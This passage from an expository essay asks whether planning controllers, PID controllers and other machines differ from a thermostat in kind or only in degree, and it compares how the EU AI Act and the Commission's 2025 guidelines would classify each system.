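The planning controller can use the same model to find a new schedule if the electricity company moves its price rise from 07:00 to 08:00, or if the family goes on holiday and wants only to stop the pipes from freezing. An engineer would have to give the thermostat a new rule or a timer to get either schedule.

A sceptic could reply that the model isn't necessary. An engineer could run the planning controller in advance for every temperature and time of day, and store its actions in a table. A controller that used this table would heat the house in the same way without predicting anything. If planning makes a difference in kind, these two controllers would be of different kinds even though they behave identically.

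I think a defender of the distinction should accept this. The two controllers behave alike until the price changes, and then only the planner gives the right answer. The engineer could extend the table to cover other prices, houses and purposes, but each addition would multiply its size, while the planner would need only a few new numbers. So the distinction concerns how a machine would handle changes nobody prepared it for.

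On this view, the chess engine and the planning controller differ in kind from a thermostat, and the cooling system probably does too. The frozen classifier and the PID controller don't differ from it in kind, so many machines that people call AI would have more in common with a thermostat than with a planning controller.

### Why it might be a difference of degree

The PID controller makes this boundary harder to maintain because its integral term behaves somewhat like a model. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) uses a home thermostat to explain control theory's internal model principle. Under this principle, a controller can completely cancel a type of disturbance only if it contains a copy of whatever generates it. For a sudden and lasting change, the copy is an integrator.

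If it becomes 3 °C colder outside and stays that way, the integral grows until the heater supplies enough extra heat to offset the loss. The stored value then carries information about the outdoor temperature, although the controller has no outdoor sensor. But that value can't be used to predict what would happen if the heater were off, so it isn't a world model in the sense that Richens and colleagues use.

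Planning can also shrink until it looks like switching. Suppose that a planning controller looks only ten minutes ahead and wants the room to be as close as possible to 20 °C. With the heater on, the room will be 1 °C warmer by then, and with the heater off it will be 0.5 °C cooler. At 19 °C the controller will choose "on", because 20 °C is better than 18.5 °C. At 20 °C it will choose "off", because 19.5 °C is closer to the target than 21 °C. The two choices are equally good when

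$$20.5 - T = T - 19, \quad\text{so}\quad T = 19.75$$

This controller always behaves exactly like a thermostat that switches at 19.75 °C with no dead band. If engineers let it look twenty minutes ahead, then an hour, then a day, its behaviour will gradually diverge from the thermostat's.

Engineers treat these methods as related and compatible. Mulayim and colleagues call the boundary between planning and model-based reinforcement learning "blurry", since both use a model and either can update it from data. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe the methods as layers attached to the same heating and cooling plant. In the house in Indiana, the AI system turned the thermostat up or down, as a householder does, and the thermostat controlled the heat.

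Virgo and colleagues make a more general argument by applying a single definition of regulation to a thermostat that controls a room and an organism that controls its own temperature. The two would then differ only in how detailed a set of beliefs an observer could ascribe to them. But their theorem also covers a doorstop, so it can't show that a thermostat and an organism are alike in any way that matters for intelligence.

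A series of small steps doesn't prove that there is no difference in kind, either. The controller that looks ten minutes ahead behaves like a thermostat, but it calculates and compares two possible futures, which a thermostat doesn't do. Whether the difference seems one of kind or degree depends on whether we compare what the machines do or how they do it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* combines the two answers by requiring an agent to have at least some perception, intent, constraint, feedback and ability to judge what matters, and treating agency above this minimum as a matter of degree.

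### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have also had to distinguish AI systems from simpler machines, because a law about AI should not apply to every household appliance. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), updated in 2023, has almost the same wording.

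A digital thermostat meets most of the other conditions in the Act. It works without constant human control, it has an objective, and its decisions affect a physical environment. Under the Act, an AI system "may" adapt after people start using it, so a thermostat isn't excluded for failing to learn. Whether it counts as an AI system therefore depends almost entirely on what "infer" means. In the ordinary sense, a thermostat arguably infers from a reading of 17 °C that the heater should be on.

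The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interprets "infer" more broadly, but in a way that covers fewer systems. It says that inferring "how to generate outputs" refers to how people build a system. Developers must have used an AI technique, either machine learning or a method that reasons from encoded knowledge. The Act's preamble excludes systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons". The Commission cites a 2024 OECD memorandum for the distinction between building a system and using it.

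A bimetallic thermostat fails even earlier, because the guidelines require an AI system to run on computation. The guidelines give these results for the rest of the series.

| System | AI system under the guidelines? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Digital thermostat or PID controller | no | People wrote the whole rule |
| Planning controller | unclear | The guidelines list search and optimisation among AI techniques, but exclude some systems used for optimisation |
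| Habit-learning thermostat | depends on the method | Simple averages don't count, but more complex learning does |
| Cooling by reinforcement learning | probably | Reinforcement learning is an AI technique |
| Minimax chess engine | no | It uses "classical heuristics" |
| Frozen image classifier | yes | It learned from labelled images |

In the Commission's own examples, a chess engine that looks many moves ahead falls into the same group as the thermostat, while a classifier that can't plan at all falls into the other. This is nearly the opposite of the result we get if we sort systems by prediction and planning.

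The reasons are also hard to reconcile. The guidelines exclude minimax because it applies rules people wrote, but a few pages earlier they count search and expert-written rules as AI techniques. They also exclude a system that uses machine learning to predict demand on a satellite network and allocate its capacity, partly because it performs about as well as older methods. The cooling system, which does a similar job in a building, seems to count as AI, but the case for including it would be weaker if it had saved no energy.

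The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) criticised the European Commission's guidelines when they were first published in February 2025. The Commission adopted the formal version that July. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* describes them as open to change as new cases arise. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Act places no requirements on the great majority of AI systems, so the definition matters less than one might expect.

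Like Dretske's theory of belief, the legal test makes a system's status depend on its history. Suppose two PID controllers have the same values of $K_p$, $T_i$ and $T_d$. An engineer tuned one using a standard recipe. She turned up the proportional term until the temperature swung steadily, set $K_p$ to 60 per cent of that level, and calculated the other two values from the time each swing took. A reinforcement learning program tuned the other by trial and error. The two controllers would heat a house in exactly the same way, but the engineer's is clearly not an AI system under the guidelines, and the other one might be.
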